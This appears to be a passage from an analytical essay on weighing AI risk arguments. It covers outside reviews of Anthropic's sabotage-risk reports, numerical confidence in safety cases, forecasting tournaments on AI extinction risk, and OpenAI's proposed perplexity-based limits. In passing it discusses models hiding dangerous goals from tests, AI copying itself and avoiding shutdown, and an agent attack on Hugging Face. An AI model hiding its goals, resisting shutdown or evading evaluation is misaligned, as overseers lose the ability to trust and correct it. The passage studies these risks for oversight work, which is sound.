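A company that wants to use or sell a model has a reason to look for arguments that the model is safe, and weak ones are easy to invent, as a critic of Sinick's method pointed out. A long document can also hide which arguments matter. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to identify the evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. METR also objected, in its review of the Opus 4.6 report, that Anthropic had never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would point to dangerous goals. Without such a standard, a company could reach the same conclusion whatever its tests showed.

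The report on Opus 4.6 also cited a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. At first, three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, and all of them changed their answers. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Even without pressure, checking only the unwelcome answers would bias the result, because answers that underestimated the model would go uncorrected.

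Outside review partly protects against this. During the 2025 pilot, METR's list of significant issues fell from six to three and its list of minor ones from 17 to nine, largely because Anthropic revised its report. METR also removed two significant issues and six minor ones after Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report.

Stating assumptions also helps, because later readers can check whether they still hold. Anthropic listed the conditions under which its conclusions would apply to future models. METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model on a large scale, possibly with weaker safeguards.

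These protections have limits. METR dropped some objections because of private information that readers cannot assess. A revision can also improve an argument without making the model any safer.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

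In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it has since started giving a METR team wider access, similar to that of employees, and that METR will publish its findings. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and argues that outside review is a way to be accountable when it cannot publish sensitive information.

Reviews differ in what reviewers can see and what they can publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, before the wider access began. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more private material. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions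 about risk, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Better access therefore gave the reviewers more evidence, but the public could check little more of it.

METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in October 2025 and again in March, May and November 2026. This agreement is strong evidence for the rating only if METR would probably have rejected a wrong one. If a reviewer accepts 95% of correct ratings and 50% of wrong ones, its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. METR's criticism of the supporting arguments suggests that it would object to a wrong rating, although rejecting an argument is easier than telling a company that its model is too dangerous.

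### Putting numbers on confidence

Anthropic and METR mostly describe the risk in words, which are hard to add up. If each of the eight routes had a 0.5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe from these routes could be as high as 4%. Someone might call 0.5% "very low" but not 4%. METR accepted Anthropic's inference that low risk on every route means low risk overall, but whether that inference holds depends on how low the risk on each route is.

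Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that a proper risk assessment needs a number for confidence in a claim. Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that a shutdown system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. If the claim is wrong, the system might fail every time. The probability that it fails on the next demand could then be as high as:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01001

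This is about 1 in 100, or 1,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) work on making such cautious claims mathematically precise in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They expect expert judgement to remain important, because engineers can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true.

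Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose calculating confidence from how a case divides its claims into sub-claims. When every sub-claim is necessary, a cautious calculation is easy, because the total doubt cannot exceed the sum of the separate doubts. For example, three sub-claims with 5% doubt each leave at most 15% doubt about the main claim, however the sub-claims are related.

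Separate lines of argument are harder to combine. Even the seemingly cautious approach of counting only the strongest line can overstate confidence. In Littlewood and Wright's example, two successful lines together left more doubt than the stronger one alone.

Littlewood and Wright's model also requires guessing 12 numbers to combine two simplified legs, and they were surprised at how hard the results were to understand. They support using probability but warn that automated calculations can create "unwarranted confidence". They found the strange cases by working through the formulas, and doubt that anyone would notice them using a program that only printed a final figure.

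AI developers have even less evidence for the numbers. Engineers can test a shutdown system on thousands of realistic demands, but nobody knows how often a model with dangerous goals would pass Anthropic's tests. In the calculation about Opus 4.6, raising from 5% to 50% the chance that a model could hide its goals increased the final risk fivefold, so a company that wanted a low figure could choose 5%.

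However, writing "very unlikely" relies on the same guess without stating it, so a reviewer has less to challenge. If Anthropic had published a range for each claim and recalculated the total at both ends of those ranges, readers could have seen how much METR's uncertainty about the third claim mattered. Some engineers instead recommend writing a second argument that explains how far to trust the first, partly to keep unnecessary arguments out of the safety case.

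## Disagreeing about speculative strategies

Reviewers of a safety case can at least look at test results, but nobody can test in advance whether AI will wipe out humanity this century or whether an agreement between companies would prevent it. People who disagree about such claims can only compare arguments and estimates. One research group has closely studied what happens when they do.

### Eight weeks of organised argument

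In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers encouraged participants to write persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts, but neither group persuaded the other much.

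The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other specialists worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

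Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. A crux was a question that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answer would change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 cruxes. The participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and hour-long forecasts on four.

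| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first estimate) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (final estimate) | 0.12% | 20% |
| Before 2100, AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
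| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

Such stubbornness is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in similar projects whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could at least design studies together, but the forecasters could not design a study of a catastrophe in 2100.

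Each group could summarise the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. Both groups argued from a chain of assumptions. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. One concerned participant called these "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Eight weeks of discussion did not settle which description was better. Carlsmith and Soares had earlier disagreed in the same way.

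Some of the gap comes from defining an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which excludes a future in which AI permanently rules over billions of living people. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* estimated that extinction accounts for perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes. The two groups were much closer on the broader question about the next 1,000 years but remained far apart on whether AI would kill most people this century.

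### Questions that might close the gap

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, the answer to this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than the answer to any other.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair.

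| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The pair start 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would widen to 30.3 points if evaluators found the abilities and narrow to 19.2 if they did not. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's two probabilities for the finding into one of about 22%, which makes the expected gap:

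0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6

The best question they found would therefore remove about one point, or 5% of the disagreement. The reduction depends on whose probability for the finding is right. If it is the concerned participant's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because people cannot consistently expect new evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction. If it is the sceptic's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. Most of the expected agreement comes from the chance that nothing alarming is found and the concerned participant lowers their estimate.

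A positive answer requires all three abilities. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would not be enough, because breaking into a company's systems does not show that a model can copy itself or resist shutdown.

For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, Nanda and Ngo, halved theirs. The median sceptic's estimate would not change. Participants probably saw such a change as a sign that strong new evidence had appeared, but each group mainly trusted its own experts to recognise it.

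One question was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few other famous mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. The sceptics made the better forecast, but the result hardly affects the main dispute. The median concerned participant had expected such news to lower their estimate to 20%, and the median sceptic had expected to stay near 0.1%.

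These conditional estimates are unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. When the organisers asked again and recommended an hour's work, the median answer was 17%. The 5% figure is therefore rough too.

### Which side has forecast better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These questions covered subjects such as bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

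Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. According to the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that happened, while experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters also predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

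If one forecaster gives an event a 24.6% chance and another gives it 9.7%, and the event happens, that favours the first forecaster by a factor of 2.5. Several such events would favour the experts more strongly, but by less than multiplying the 2.5s together suggests, because rapid progress in AI contributed to all of them. The averages also leave out any advances that did not happen, for which a low probability would have been the better forecast.

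This record is mostly evidence about a part of the argument that both sides accept. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration agreed that very capable AI would probably exist by 2100. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report doubted his later premises, about how much harm the systems would do and whether people could stop them. A forecaster can underestimate the speed of AI progress and still be right about those later steps. The record does count against one of the sceptics' arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough.

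In a newer survey, the institute asked several kinds of experts to choose between descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. One critic objected that respondents could not reject all three. If some expected even less progress than the slow description, their answers would make the group appear to expect more progress than it did. Nobody can fully score these forecasts until the period ends.

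### How far to defer to other forecasters

The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's argument a 1% chance of being right overall, compared with his original 5%, and he had to decide how much to defer to them. He would have become more worried if their figures had been higher than his, so to be consistent, he became somewhat less worried when they were lower.

The size of the change depends on what he expected. Suppose a person starts at 10%, thinks it 80% likely that a group will give a lower figure, and would rise to 18% if it did not. The lower figure should then bring the person down only to 8%, because the two possible results must average out at the starting point:

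0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 18% = 10%

Carlsmith had not forecast how worried the superforecasters would be, but he thought he would have expected them to be less worried than he was. He already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried. He also changed his view little because their written arguments had not persuaded him, their record on long-term questions was less well established, and his last premise was partly about ethics.

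The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. Carlsmith suggested that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at finding new ones. That skill might not show in their written arguments, so he could find the arguments unconvincing and still have reason to trust their forecasts.

He compared himself to the experts in the 2022 tournament who kept disagreeing with superforecasters even after arguing about it. A participant replied that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their own group, and that most superforecasters there had not examined the arguments closely. If so, the tournament is weak evidence of what superforecasters would conclude after serious study. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did study the arguments, and their median estimate ended at 0.12%. But the organisers had chosen them for their low estimates, so they don't represent superforecasters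 in general.

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to rule out this kind of lasting disagreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start with the same beliefs and it is common knowledge what each has concluded and that all are rational. The paper also notes doubts about applying the theorem to real disputes, especially the assumption of shared starting beliefs. The sceptics tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

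Some people conclude that a strong argument of one's own should sometimes outweigh the crowd's view. The case for this is strongest when they can point to something the crowd has overlooked, though people with bad arguments also believe they can. It is also strong when everyone in the crowd relies on the same assumption, because twenty forecasters who all reason from the slow pace of past change provide little more evidence than one. The case is weaker when the crowd can state the argument accurately and still rejects it, as the sceptics could.

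People can defer partly to the crowd without adopting its figure. Suppose someone's own argument implies a 20% risk and the crowd says 1%. If that person thinks the crowd is 70% likely to be right, the combined estimate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1%, or 6.7%. This is about a third of the person's original estimate, but still almost seven times the crowd's.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's objections

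AI companies are now arguing about a plan that nobody can test in full. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development in November 2026, with perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

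OpenAI measures its models' loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on internal code kept out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which is a perplexity of 2.7, assuming the usual natural logarithm. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Under the proposal, companies would not pass the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

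On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if they could not understand it. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

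Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but raised several objections to the measure. Some would be fatal to the plan if left unresolved, while others would only make it less useful.

| Objection | Would it sink the plan by itself? | Possible repair |
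|---|---|---|
| Each company tests on its own code, so nobody can compare the figures | No, since each company could still have its own limit | A shared test that companies cannot see in advance |
| The measure is easy to game | Yes, if companies score themselves | Outside evaluators |
| It misses abilities that models gain in later training | Yes, if it is the only limit | Tests of the finished model |
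| Companies would turn to more reinforcement learning | Only if this did more harm than the limit prevented | A limit on that training too |

Kaplan supports the third objection by comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The difference arose after the stage of training that perplexity measures. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much 15.5 points on a private index matter, but the example shows that a limit on perplexity alone would not prevent some increases in ability.

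Companies normally want their models to score well on a test, but a company close to the limit would want its model to score worse. It could game the test by leaving code that resembles the test material out of early training and adding it later.

The fourth objection depends on two assumptions, that companies would respond to a limit by shifting to reinforcement learning and that this route is more dangerous. The Rupture Brief quotes Anthropic as saying only that the route "may be" more dangerous. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a limit, 6% with a limit and no shift, and 12% with a limit and a shift. The limit then reduces the overall risk unless the shift is more than two thirds likely. A supporter can therefore accept the objection and still favour the plan. To reject the plan on this ground, a critic has to argue for similar estimates under which the limit increases the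 overall risk.

The four objections come from two faults, so counting them as four separate reasons to reject the plan would exaggerate the case against it. The first fault is that companies score themselves on private code, and the second is that the measure ignores the later stages of training. Outside evaluators with a common test would fix most of the first fault. Kaplan's post proposes placing evaluators inside the companies, but neither of OpenAI's essays included outside checks.

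### Norms for arguing about such plans, and their costs

Critics who list a plan's assumptions should say which ones the plan needs. tlevin's argument about partial wins depended on this question. An agreement on perplexity needs every leading company to join if its purpose is to stop superintelligence, but fewer would be enough if its purpose is to gain a few months for safety work. But a defender can also abandon each assumption as soon as a critic defeats it, and claim that it was never necessary. Defenders can avoid the suspicion that they are doing this by marking the necessary assumptions before anyone criticizes the plan.

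It also helps to say which assumption one rejects, and Carlsmith separated his premises for this purpose. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral views. Each kind needs a different reply. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 challenges a factual premise, and more data could settle it. His worry about reinforcement learning concerns cause and effect. However, asking people to name the assumption they reject puts those with many small doubts at a disadvantage. Someone who gives each of five independent assumptions an 80% chance has no single one to reject but still expects the plan to fail about two times in three. They can follow Karnofsky's advice and say how uncertain the whole argument seems.

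Anyone who multiplies probabilities should also estimate the conclusion directly, preferably before seeing the stages, and compare the two figures. The survey about Carlsmith's report asked superforecasters to do this. If someone first gives the perplexity plan a 10% chance of working and then calculates 33% from five assumptions, they may have left out an assumption. But a direct estimate can be little more than a vague feeling, and a vivid story can inflate it. When the figures differ, both should be checked rather than averaged, because averaging would hide the problem.

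Sinick's investor had to look for a common cause that could explain all the good signs, and people in a dispute should look for one behind their own arguments. Many of the sceptics would find the assumption that AI will change the world no faster than earlier technologies did, and the concerned group would find their trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Admitting this is risky, because opponents can quote the admission and ignore the arguments. Opponents can also invent a hidden cause, such as a wish to seem important, for almost any set of arguments. Whoever proposes a common cause should say how likely it is and what evidence would count against it.

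Sinick's critics noticed that people easily find arguments for what they already believe, and searching equally hard on the other side protects against this. A reader who has learned four objections to perplexity should also look for points in its favour. OpenAI has tracked the measure since at least 2019, and it is available before later training makes a model more capable, so it could give an early warning. OpenAI also says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September despite the competitive disadvantage, which suggests a company can hold back at least briefly. A thorough search takes time, though, and the sceptics' median moved by only 0.02 percentage points after 80 hours. Equal effort can also produce two lists of equal length even when the evidence mostly favours one side, so the strength of each argument still matters more than the number of arguments.

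Finally, a plan's length or oddity does not refute it. The steps to extinction may each be very likely, or closely linked like Swinburne's red widgets, so their number is not a strong argument in itself, although several sceptics treated it as one. It would be unusual for rival companies to agree to limit their best products, which is a fair reason to start with a low probability but not to lower it again at every step. Karnofsky's demand for more robust arguments behind stranger actions is compatible with this, because it concerns when to act and leaves people free to investigate.

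Following this last norm means giving up a quick filter. Most long and strange plans are probably bad, and nobody has time to examine them all. A busy reader can reasonably put one aside because of its length, but should say that they have not examined it, rather than that it is wrong.
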